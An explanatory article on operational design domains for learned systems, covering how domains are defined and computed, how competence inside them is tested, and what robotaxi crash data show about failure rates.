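# Restricting learned systems to operating domains whose limits are understood

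## What it means to restrict a learned system to a known domain

An operational design domain, or domain, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, such as particular roads, weather, speeds, patients or tasks. Restricting a system to its domain means letting it run only while those conditions hold, and handing the job to something or someone else when they do not. The term was first used for self-driving cars, and people now also use it for aircraft, trains, ships and farm robots. This restriction matters most for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Such a system can be reliable in some conditions and fail in others that look much the same to a person. Neither its maker (whoever develops or supplies it) nor its user (the driver, doctor, company or army that puts it to work) can find the boundary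 between those conditions by inspecting the design.

### Why the limits are hard to see

A conventional program that keeps a boiler below 80 degrees contains the number 80 somewhere, and an engineer can find that line, check it and change it. A learned system contains a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers typically collect examples, such as photographs labelled with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the answers as often as possible. No line of code in the trained model defines a dog or a runway. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog. A tester cannot trace the mistake to a place in the code, because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean.

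Engineers accept this because many tasks have no good alternative. For example, nobody has managed to define a runway in terms of pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) observes that people mostly use learned models where they cannot properly specify the operating conditions. The examples then serve as the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) points out that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Safety between the examples depends on the assumption that the system behaves smoothly, so that an input between two familiar ones should get a response between theirs.

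The assumption that a system will meet inputs like its training examples can fail without anyone noticing. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence for bears. It could do well on photographs like its training examples and still fail to recognize a bear on grass. They also describe a frequent problem with medical imaging systems, which engineers train at a university hospital and then install in one with a very different mix of patients. Training reduces the overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, and cases that are rare at one hospital may be common at another.

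A learned system's operating domain is easier to describe than its task. Nobody can write a 
full recipe for recognising a runway in an image, but people and instruments can check the hour, the visibility and the aircraft's position. Restricting the domain is attractive for this reason, but describing it in these terms also causes much of the difficulty. The model receives pixels, not weather data, so a boundary defined by weather may not match the point where the model's performance changes.

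### The term and its older relatives

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

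The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this wording for aircraft in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It kept "specifically designed to function" and added "as intended". It also applied the definition to an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a system that contains the model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. EASA uses a separate term, "operational domain", for the whole system. It also added that the domain consists of operating parameters with their "range and distribution", so the domain includes each parameter's limits and how often each value occurs. EASA (2026) has since opened a proposed new issue of the paper for comment, so the details may change.

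The practice is much older than the term. A medical device's indications for use specify the condition it treats or diagnoses and the patients it is meant for. An aircraft's flight envelope gives the combinations of speed, altitude and load at which it can fly safely. EASA notes that its rules for large aeroplanes already require applicants to identify the operating and environmental conditions, though less formally than is needed for machine learning. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its systems should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. Engineers can use aerodynamics to predict roughly where a wing will stall before anybody flies it, but there is no comparable theory for predicting where a large learned model will start to fail, so its maker has to find out mostly by trying it.

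### Four sets of conditions

In an invented example, a camera on an aircraft feeds a model that finds the runway in each image during landing. The maker states the domain as daylight, clear air without fog, rain or snow, a single runway with painted markings in full view, and an aircraft within three nautical miles on a normal approach path. The maker trained the model on photographs from thirty airports. Dario and colleagues used a very similar domain in a real experiment.

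People easily confuse four things here:

- the stated domain, which the maker wrote down;
- the training data, which cover whatever the photographs happen to show;
- the competence region, meaning the conditions in which the system in fact performs well enough, whether or not anyone has mapped them;
- the conditions that the aircraft actually meets.

The term "operational domain" is used inconsistently. *Narrow frame provides safety*, an introduction to the subject from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, uses it for the conditions a system actually encounters, while EASA uses it for the conditions a system is designed for.

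"Daylight" in the stated domain includes the hour after sunrise. If the photographers all worked between ten and three, the training data contain no images of runways with long shadows across them. An image with such shadows is inside the domain but out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the data used to train and test the model. Training data can also include images from outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked a public training set of 12,212 synthetic landing images against their stated approach path, only 7,868 (about 64%) were inside it. They removed the rest before training.

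Resemblance to the training data does not guarantee a right answer either. The model may mistake a straight canal for the runway at one of its own thirty airports, and it may work well in a haze that none of the photographs show. Dario and colleagues trained a small detection model on images without fog, then added artificial fog to their test images. The share of images with an error rose from 20% to between 24% and 29%, depending on the fog's thickness. So the model still made no errors on more than 70% of images in the thickest fog, although the stated domain excludes fog.

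A model can also fail inside its stated domain. It may miss a pale concrete runway in a desert at noon because the runway's edges blend into the sand, even though the scene meets every condition on the maker's list. In the experiment, the worst case was visual noise of the kind a faulty camera might produce. At its strongest, the noise raised the share of images with an error to 82%. The stated domain did not exclude noisy cameras, and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude had not changed.

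A system in service can end up out of domain, that is, outside its stated conditions, by chance or by someone's decision. An aircraft may begin its approach in clear air and fly into a shower two miles out. Or an airline may schedule the system for night cargo flights, which raises the question of whether the airline has departed from the system's intended purpose, the use the maker's documents specify. If the maker could reasonably have expected night flights anyway, they count as foreseeable misuse.

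The world may also come to differ from the training data while every stated condition still holds. Suppose a solar farm is built beside a runway, and from the air its panels look like a second strip. The maker's description of the domain doesn't mention solar farms, so the aircraft is still within it. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the domain as described but would have fallen outside it if the description had included one more parameter.

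Finally, the number of failures depends on how often the system meets conditions outside its competence region, which can change even when the model and the stated domain do not. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the numbers reversed, and 90.7% with roughly three dogs to every four cats, his figure for Germany. Each score is correct for its mix of animals. Similarly, if a system recognises asphalt runways more reliably than concrete ones, an airline that moves its aircraft to a region of concrete runways will have more failures with the same system. EASA's mention of distribution matters for this reason.

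Of the four, the competence region is the one people would most like to consult, but nobody can map it. Dario and colleagues define theirs as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and call it "purely theoretical" because drawing it would require the right answer and the model's answer for every possible image. If the region covers conditions instead of single images, somebody also has to decide what "well enough" means. In light haze, the same model may be good enough to draw a pilot's attention to a runway but far from good enough to land the aircraft unaided.

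### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

A restriction has to match the stated domain, which anyone can read, to the system's competence region, the set of conditions it can handle, which can only be estimated. If the stated domain is too broad, a system that locates runways will run in conditions it cannot handle and give the aircraft a false runway position. A domain that is too narrow deprives the pilot of help the system could have provided.

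Dario and colleagues measure both errors for any check that accepts or rejects images. Residual hazard is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the check accepts. Availability cost is the share of all images that the model gets right and the check rejects. Their test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. An image counted as correct only if each predicted outline closely matched the true one and the model neither missed a runway nor detected a false one. Without a check, the residual hazard was 20.2%. A check that rejected every image from outside the stated approach path reduced it to 15.6%, with an availability cost of 15.9%.

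The check accepted 79.5% of the images. The model erred on about 19.6% of those and about 22.4% of the rejected images, so the boundary hardly separated good performance from bad, even though it looked sensible to an engineer. The check covered only some of the stated domain's conditions, because the images came with no record of the weather, and a fuller description might have done better. Still, a maker who tested the model only on accepted images could not have known how little its error rate differed on the rejected ones.

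Widening the domain lets the system run in more conditions where it may fail, while narrowing it rules out more conditions where the system would work. Shrinking the domain to nothing would remove the remaining hazard but make the system useless. Barring a competent system can reduce safety as well as revenue, because whatever replaces it may be worse. Turning off a landing system does little harm if a rested pilot can easily land by eye, but a tired pilot at an unfamiliar airport may be safer with it on. To reduce both errors together, the maker has to describe the domain better or change what the model can do.

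### What a restriction depends on

A manual can limit a system to daylight and clear air, but the aircraft can still fly into fog. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. Each concerns something that can fail separately. The questions include where the boundaries of the domain lie, what the system should not be used for, what evidence covers abnormal conditions, how anyone will detect misuse and declining performance, and who remains responsible for a decision.

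For the runway system, the maker first needs a description of the domain that somebody can apply, one that states how many kilometres of visibility count as clear. It then needs evidence that the model is competent throughout that domain, including the early mornings. In flight, a runtime monitor has to check whether the system is still within its domain or its competence. The National Academies warn that a detector that relies on learned vision to spot fog will make its own mistakes. The model may also be able to abstain, which means declining to answer when its confidence is too low. When the learned system is not allowed to continue, a fallback takes over, such as a simpler controller, a person or a safe stop. Fraunhofer's example is a vehicle that leaves its domain and goes to a nearby roadside parking lot to wait for instructions.

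The maker will have to revise the domain as airports change and failures come to light. Pilots also need to understand the domain, especially where it is only a stated limit, which exists in the instructions, rather than an enforced limit, which the product makes hard or impossible to exceed. After an accident, somebody has to decide how to divide responsibility between the maker and the user.

Doing one of these parts well does not make up for doing another badly. In the runway experiment, the check on the approach path took each aircraft's position and attitude directly from the image records, so it applied the boundary about as accurately as any monitor could. But the boundary was in the wrong place, so the check rejected more than three images that the model got right for every one that the model got wrong.

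## Writing down the domain

Experts usually write a domain by hand, early in a system's development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that this works well when the experts understand both the system and its surroundings. It gets harder as conditions multiply and depend on one another. The paper proposes computing the domain from recorded data instead.

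### Conditions, ranges and rules

An expert starts from a taxonomy, meaning an ordered list of the conditions that might matter. The British standards body, BSI, published a standard taxonomy for road vehicles in 2020 as PAS 1883, and it informed the international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). The current edition of PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

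Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) summarises the list's three main branches. Scenery covers whatever cannot move, such as roads, bridges and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather and other states of the atmosphere, and dynamic elements are all the movable objects. Each branch divides further. For example, ISO splits environmental conditions into weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity, and splits weather into temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall.

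The expert gives each condition on the list its allowed values. ISO's format provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, such as "in rain, only on roads with a limit below 40 miles per hour". The expert also has to decide whether listed conditions that the definition doesn't mention are inside the domain. A permissive definition includes them, and a restrictive one excludes them. The restrictive kind is more cautious, but neither helps with a condition that is missing from the list, like the solar farm beside the runway. ASAM, a standards association of carmakers and their suppliers, concludes that a domain can only be complete relative to a taxonomy, and that no taxonomy is exhaustive.

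ASAM made this point in the concept paper for OpenODD, its machine-readable format for describing domains. It released the first full version in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write a domain as a spreadsheet or as structured text and convert between the two, so that a simulator and a regulator can work from the same description. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen manager has described how the company's affiliate MOIA America is implementing the format. A domain in this format does not describe behaviour, which engineers write separately in scenarios. For example, the domain may allow other cars on a single-lane road, but a scenario specifies what those cars do.

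For the invented runway system, an expert might write:

- **Scenery:** one paved runway with painted markings, all of it in view.
- **Environment:** sun above the horizon, visibility of at least 10 kilometres, no fog, rain or snow.
- **Moving objects:** no other aircraft or vehicle on the runway.
- **The aircraft itself:** between 0.5 and 3 nautical miles from the touchdown point, and between 150 and 1,000 feet above it.
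- **Linking rules:** seen from the touchdown point, the aircraft is between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees above the horizontal. If the sun is lower than 10 degrees, it is not within 30 degrees of the aircraft's heading.

The linking rules are easy to leave out because the lines above them look complete on their own. But separate limits on distance and height allow an aircraft to be half a mile out at 1,000 feet, where the angle down to the runway is about 18 degrees, or three miles out at 150 feet, where the angle is close to zero. Neither happens on a normal approach, so neither is likely to be in the training or test images. On a graph, the allowed distances and heights form a rectangle, and the rule about the angle keeps only about a fifth of it. Without that rule, the domain also includes the other four fifths, where nobody has tried the system.

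The problem grows with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four bands each give over a million combinations, and tests that cover every band of every parameter can still miss nearly all of these combinations. Experts can write down the rules they know, such as how a car's smallest turning circle grows with its speed. Christensen and colleagues consider many other links between parameters almost impossible to define in advance, especially those that depend on something as complicated as weather.

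### Sorting data against the boundary

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues wrote *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) as part of an industry effort to draft a certification standard. At the time, aviation standards had no process for developing an operating domain. The paper describes a domain by three groups of parameters: the environment, the aircraft's operation, and the health of the system, including whether it must cope with a failed sensor. It then classifies each data point by where it lies relative to the domain's boundary.

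Their example is a model used during take-off. The domain of the component containing the model runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's own domain starts at sea level.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
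| Nominal | Inside, away from the boundary | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the boundary | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Really outside, but moved inside by a data error | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside as written, but outside if the description had one more parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

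Some corners cannot occur. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet falls within both ranges, but no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and count it as an outlier. As with the runway rectangle, a person noticed one impossible combination and excluded it.

Outliers and novelties are useful because they show a maker that the boundary is in the wrong place. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If the system encounters such a speed in service, either somebody has used it on an aircraft it was not meant for, or the maker forgot a requirement and should extend the range to Mach 0.5. A novelty shows that the description of the domain is too loose. In the example, it leaves out air temperature, so in warm air the model responds to Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor generally cannot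 catch a novelty in flight, because if the maker had known what to measure, that quantity would already be a parameter of the domain.

The scheme gives engineers names for their mistakes, but someone must still define the domain's boundary before anyone can sort data against it. Kaakai and colleagues did not test experimentally whether teams that use the categories define better boundaries.

### Computing the boundary from records

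Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use an algorithm to draw the domain from a set of records. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the parameter values at one moment, such as an altitude and a speed. Somebody has labelled these records as inside the domain, and may also have supplied others known to be outside it.

Around each inside record xᵢ the algorithm places a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. With a single parameter it is

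αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the kernel's width. With several parameters, each has a width of its own. The algorithm then combines the kernels into an affinity, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the records support a condition x:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The term 1 − αᵢ(x) is the part of x that record i leaves uncovered. The product of these terms is the part that no record covers, and 1 minus that product is the affinity. A condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold.

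If one parameter has records at 0 and 2 and each kernel has a width of 1, both kernels have the value exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, at point 1, where there is no record. Each leaves about 0.39 uncovered. Multiplying the two uncovered parts gives about 0.15, so the affinity is 0.85. At point 4, the kernel around 2 contributes 0.14 and the kernel around 0 almost nothing, so the affinity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, point 1 is inside the domain and point 4 is outside. With a threshold of 0.9, the domain would shrink to two separate intervals around 0 and 2, and point 1 would also be outside.

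Now suppose the maker learns that the system must not run at 1. The algorithm requires the affinity at every known outside point to stay under a limit, say 0.1. If the affinity at a point is too high, the algorithm finds the kernel that contributes most there, multiplies its variance σ² by a fixed factor, say one half, and repeats until the affinity is low enough. Here that takes six steps, three for each kernel, and leaves an affinity of about 0.04 at 1. But kernels shrink on all sides, so the affinity at −1 also drops, from 0.61 to 0.02, although the maker has learned nothing about −1. Christensen and colleagues measured this side effect in 72 test configurations. At worst, 5% of the valid test points that had been inside the domain fell outside it.

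If the width is fixed, repeated records can enlarge the domain. With a width of 1, having five records at 2 instead of one raises the affinity at 4 from 0.14 to 0.52, which brings point 4 into the domain. In one of the paper's tests with fixed widths, the furthest wrongly accepted point moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units beyond the true boundary as records accumulated. Christensen and colleagues therefore merge near-identical records and set the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring ones. With those widths, the overshoot shrank to 0.1 units.

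To set the threshold, they hold back some inside records, compute their affinities, and pick a value that no more than a chosen share of future records, say 10%, should fall below. This works if future conditions are drawn in the same way as the records held back. It limits how often the domain wrongly excludes something but guarantees nothing about what it wrongly lets in.

### What justifies the unvisited point

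The two records don't show that the system works at 1. The formula assigns 0.85 because 1 is close to both of them, and the width alone determines what counts as close. For this example, the paper's rule for setting widths gives 1.01, almost exactly the width assumed above. But the rule scales the width to the gap, so two records always give their midpoint an affinity of about 0.85, however far apart they are.

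Suppose the parameter is air temperature and the records come from flights at −10 and +10 degrees Celsius. At the midpoint, 0 degrees, wet snow may stick to a camera window that stays clear at both recorded temperatures. With more records, the rule covers little of any gap that is much wider than the typical one. But it still compares gaps only with each other, so it doesn't account for how quickly the system's performance changes with temperature.

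The justification has to come from engineering knowledge. If there is good reason to think that the system and its surroundings change smoothly between 0 and 2, point 1 is probably fine. If there isn't, somebody should test the system at 1, which would give the maker a record there and remove the need for the argument. Christensen and colleagues suggest using low affinity to find gaps in the recorded data. That use avoids the difficulty because a gap is a good place to test, whatever the reason for it.

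They also prove that the computed domain converges on the true one as records accumulate, assuming the records come evenly from every part of the true domain. Flight records do not meet this assumption, because aircraft spend most of their time in a few ordinary states.

### How the kernel method performed

Christensen and colleagues first tried the kernel method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew, with 1,000 records each. They compared it with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make stretched around all the records. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the computed and true domains by the total area the two cover. For a domain made of two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488, because the hull fills in the space between the discs. For a banana shape, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. For a ring, they were nearly equal,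 at 0.892 and 0.898, because the hole that the hull wrongly fills is small.

The convex hull is a weak baseline. Two standard statistical methods for estimating data density ranked points slightly better than the kernel method on all four two-dimensional shapes. Christensen and colleagues want a boundary that does not depend on the order of the records and that provably excludes the known outside points. They do not claim to estimate density better.

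With five parameters, the choice of threshold became critical. At a threshold of 0.5, the computed domain wrongly accepted 86% of the test points that were outside the true domain. Thresholds set from held-back records excluded at least 93.6% of outside points across three test domains, including the five-dimensional one. The method also did worse when parameters were tightly linked, even though its main attraction is finding links that experts miss. It sets a separate width for each parameter, so it cannot tilt a kernel to follow a diagonal band of data. The overlap fell from 0.916 for a band parallel to an axis to 0.744 for a steeply tilted one.

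The aviation test used two experimental neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft, a vertical system that tells them to climb or descend and a horizontal system that tells them to turn. The vertical system's known domain covers cases where the other aircraft is within 3,000 feet above or below, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing or descending at up to 3,000 feet a minute, and the two will be closest within 40 seconds. Christensen and colleagues built a domain from 622,110 recorded states and compared it with the known one on a million test points. Almost everything the computed domain accepted was inside the known domain, but even at the lowest threshold it recovered only 63% of the known domain. For the horizontal system, a domain built from 385,925 records recovered 66%. With thresholds meant to exclude 10% of valid records, recovery fell to 59% for the vertical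 system and 46% for the horizontal system.

They attribute the missing part to states that never appear in the records. In support of this, the share recovered was still 63% with only 5,000 of the vertical system's records, so more records of the same kind would not help. Whether the omission is a fault depends on why the states are missing. A cautious maker may be glad to leave out what nobody has recorded, but for a collision-avoidance system the unrecorded states may include rare emergencies in which pilots most need advice.

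In another test, they treated all states with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds to go as outside the domain. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% when it had no records from the region, and 0.55% when it was given points from there marked as outside the domain.

None of these tests measured the quality of the collision-avoidance advice. Christensen and colleagues state that the computed domain shows where records are dense, and that unsafe conditions stay inside it if they are in the records. They have not tested what happens when records are mislabeled or when conditions in service differ from those in the data. People still choose the parameters and how to measure distance between them. In the horizontal system, bearings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction, but the kernels treat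 them as far apart.

### Adding how often each condition occurs

By design, the kernel method does not account for how often a condition occurs, because it merges repeated records before drawing the boundary. But EASA's definition includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. Wiesbrock builds a domain description around those frequencies, using automatic trains as his example.

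He starts, like the experts, with a structured list of things and their properties, and divides each property into classes such as "cold" and "warm". Each combination of classes is one kind of situation, and he aims to give each combination a probability. Writing these probabilities down directly is impractical for a large domain. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and four times of day, it alone needs 80 conditional probabilities, and splitting one class means revising many of them.

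Wiesbrock asks instead for the overall frequency of each class, which a weather service or railway institute can often supply, and for a short description of each dependency. An algorithm then computes the joint probabilities. Suppose 40% of days are cold, 60% are warm and 5% have snow. If temperature and snow were independent, 3% of days would be warm and snowy. Adding the rule "no snow when warm" moves all the snow to cold days, so 5% of days are cold with snow, 35% are cold without snow and 60% are warm without snow. These figures still match the original frequencies.

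Looser dependencies work in a similar way. The modeller may state that temperature follows a curve over the day, or that faster railway lines tend to have gentler bends, and add some random variation. The algorithm looks for the joint distribution that stays closest to the stated pattern without changing the overall frequencies.

A model like this assigns low probability to the untested corners of the rectangle, and testers can use it to see which combinations are common enough to matter. It doesn't determine which conditions the system should be allowed in. For example, a train's obstacle detector has to handle a person on the track, even though that is rare. The results also depend on which dependencies the modeller includes. Wiesbrock's railway model omits that cars usually slow down near a crossing, and it assumes equal probabilities in many places for simplicity. A research project has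 used a rudimentary version to generate test cases for an object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a thorough trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional methods to future work.

### Human terms and arrays of numbers

All these descriptions use terms that people chose. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid object that a neural network does not work in those terms. It receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it makes errors need not be the ones that people find difficult. In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, and no ordinary list of road conditions would have led a tester to check for that error.

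They argue that refining the human description, or testing more edge cases within it, will at best "plug a few more holes" and at worst create false confidence, because a long and precise document looks like knowledge of the system. The runway experiment gives this some support, since fog degraded the model's performance far less than camera noise did.

Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description for designing the system, then examine the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps to design safeguards and better monitors, and would retrain only when a gap was serious and nothing else dealt with it more effectively. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate findings from inside the model back into conditions in the world, and retraining could change where the model works.

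How far the objection applies depends on the model's inputs. The vertical collision-avoidance network takes in relative altitude, climb rates, time to closest approach and its own previous advice. Engineers define its domain in the same terms, so there is little to translate. For a camera system, a condition such as "daylight, no fog" is much harder to translate into pixel values.

Even for cameras, a description in human terms is useful because people can act on it. An airline can schedule flights in daylight, but it cannot schedule them by pixel values. A maker can also measure whether a human term tracks the model's failures. Wiesbrock proposes that modellers keep dividing their classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. If a runway detector fails more often in the early morning than at noon, "daylight" is too coarse and the maker should split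 it. If light haze makes no difference to the failure rate, it doesn't need its own class. The terms don't have to be everyday ones. Kaakai and colleagues include brightness, contrast and blur among their parameters. These are easy to compute from an image, and engineers can understand them.

This makes the human description a hypothesis about the model, and the maker can correct that description when the model fails. It only partly answers Ryan and McDermid, because Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could carry out the division systematically with realistic resources. It also works only for failures that share a feature someone can describe. A maker could add murals to the list after the mistake with the bus, but the next such mistake may involve an advertisement or a reflection. When failures share no such feature, the maker has to rely on checking the model's inputs and outputs while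 it runs.

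## Showing that the system is competent inside its domain

A description of a domain, even a perfect one, does not show that the system works there. For a small network, engineers can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly across a whole bounded region of inputs. The National Academies conclude that such methods do not scale to large neural networks, so makers have to rely on testing. The tests have to cover the domain, estimate how often the system errs, and catch misleading patterns it learned from the training data, such as using the snow in the background to identify bears.

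A maker who calls a system's limits well understood is claiming that, under the conditions the domain allows, including the rare ones, the system fails no more often than people can tolerate. Whether the maker can justify this claim depends on how much the system has been tested and how closely the tests resemble the work it will do.

### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose the runway system completes 300 landings without a failure. If it failed on a fraction p of landings, and landings were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 5% for p = 1%. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, so the maker can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

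The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 3,000 landings without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and any failures increase the number needed. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

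The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. If 300 aircraft land on the same runway on the same sunny afternoon, the test is closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

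That claim takes the least driving to support. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If its cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish safety by test-driving before it sold the cars. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence came in, and they expected some uncertainty to remain.

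The argument was not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) points to two predecessors in aerospace from almost a quarter of a century earlier, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini.

Kalra and Paddock's figures are for a car that can drive wherever and whenever a person can. They note that for a more limited car the method stays the same but the human benchmark has to change. Restricting a car to easier driving can therefore increase the mileage needed to show that it is no worse than human drivers. If a company keeps its cars to streets where human drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, it needs 550 million miles without a death to show this.

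### What robotaxis had shown by 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its safety data covered more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive 50 million miles.

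The total is close to the 275 million miles that RAND's test requires, but it doesn't show that Waymo passes. Those miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's summary doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million. The benchmark is also wrong for this purpose because it averages over every kind of American road.

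The evidence on injuries is much stronger because they are far more common. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes where its benchmark predicts about 1,025, and luck cannot explain a gap of that size. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

These are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, made an outside check. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires from operators of automated vehicles. These are hard to compare with records of human crashes, because companies must report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh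 and colleagues removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of them.

Of these crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, that is 68% fewer than human drivers had in the same places and years, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own later figure, although the periods and methods differ. The judgement about calling the police is subjective, so Teoh and two colleagues required at least two of the three to agree on each case. They left freeways out of the human figures because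 driverless Waymos did not use them at the time. They could not match the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by time of day.

The same data are very weak evidence about the death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports, but by the 3/n rule, 50 million miles without a death shows only that the rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average.

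Empty miles also limit what anyone can conclude from the evidence. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can get hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries per mile comes from empty cars. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, who are outside the car either way.

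In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an earlier message in the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) raises the more basic objection that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Taken strictly, this would reset the count of miles to zero each time, and no fleet could ever establish anything about deaths. In practice, an update that changes how the car signals for a turn hardly affects what its earlier miles show about braking for pedestrians, whereas a new perception model might. The old miles keep some value, but somebody has to argue how much, because the 3/n formula doesn't account for such changes.

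The result also covers only one company in particular places. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. According to Quartz, analysts note that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The reduction, 68% overall, also varied widely by city. IIHS gives 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small. Differences between the cities' human drivers may explain part of this variation. Still, a company that moved most of its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco should not expect the same average reduction.

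### Averages that hide weak spots

An average score holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a maker might test its runway detector on 10,000 images and count 50 errors, an error rate of 0.5%. If 100 of those images show fog and account for 20 of the errors, the error rate in fog is 20%.

| Images | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No fog | 9,900 | 30 | 0.3% |
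| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

If an airline moves the aircraft to a coast where the system encounters fog 10% of the time, the error rate becomes 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or about 2.3%. If the maker excludes fog from the domain, the rate falls to 0.3% wherever the airline flies.

A confidence interval does not account for a change in the mix of images. For 50 errors in 10,000 images, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%, but this reflects only random variation between samples drawn from the same mix. The 2.3% error rate falls far outside the interval because the mix has changed.

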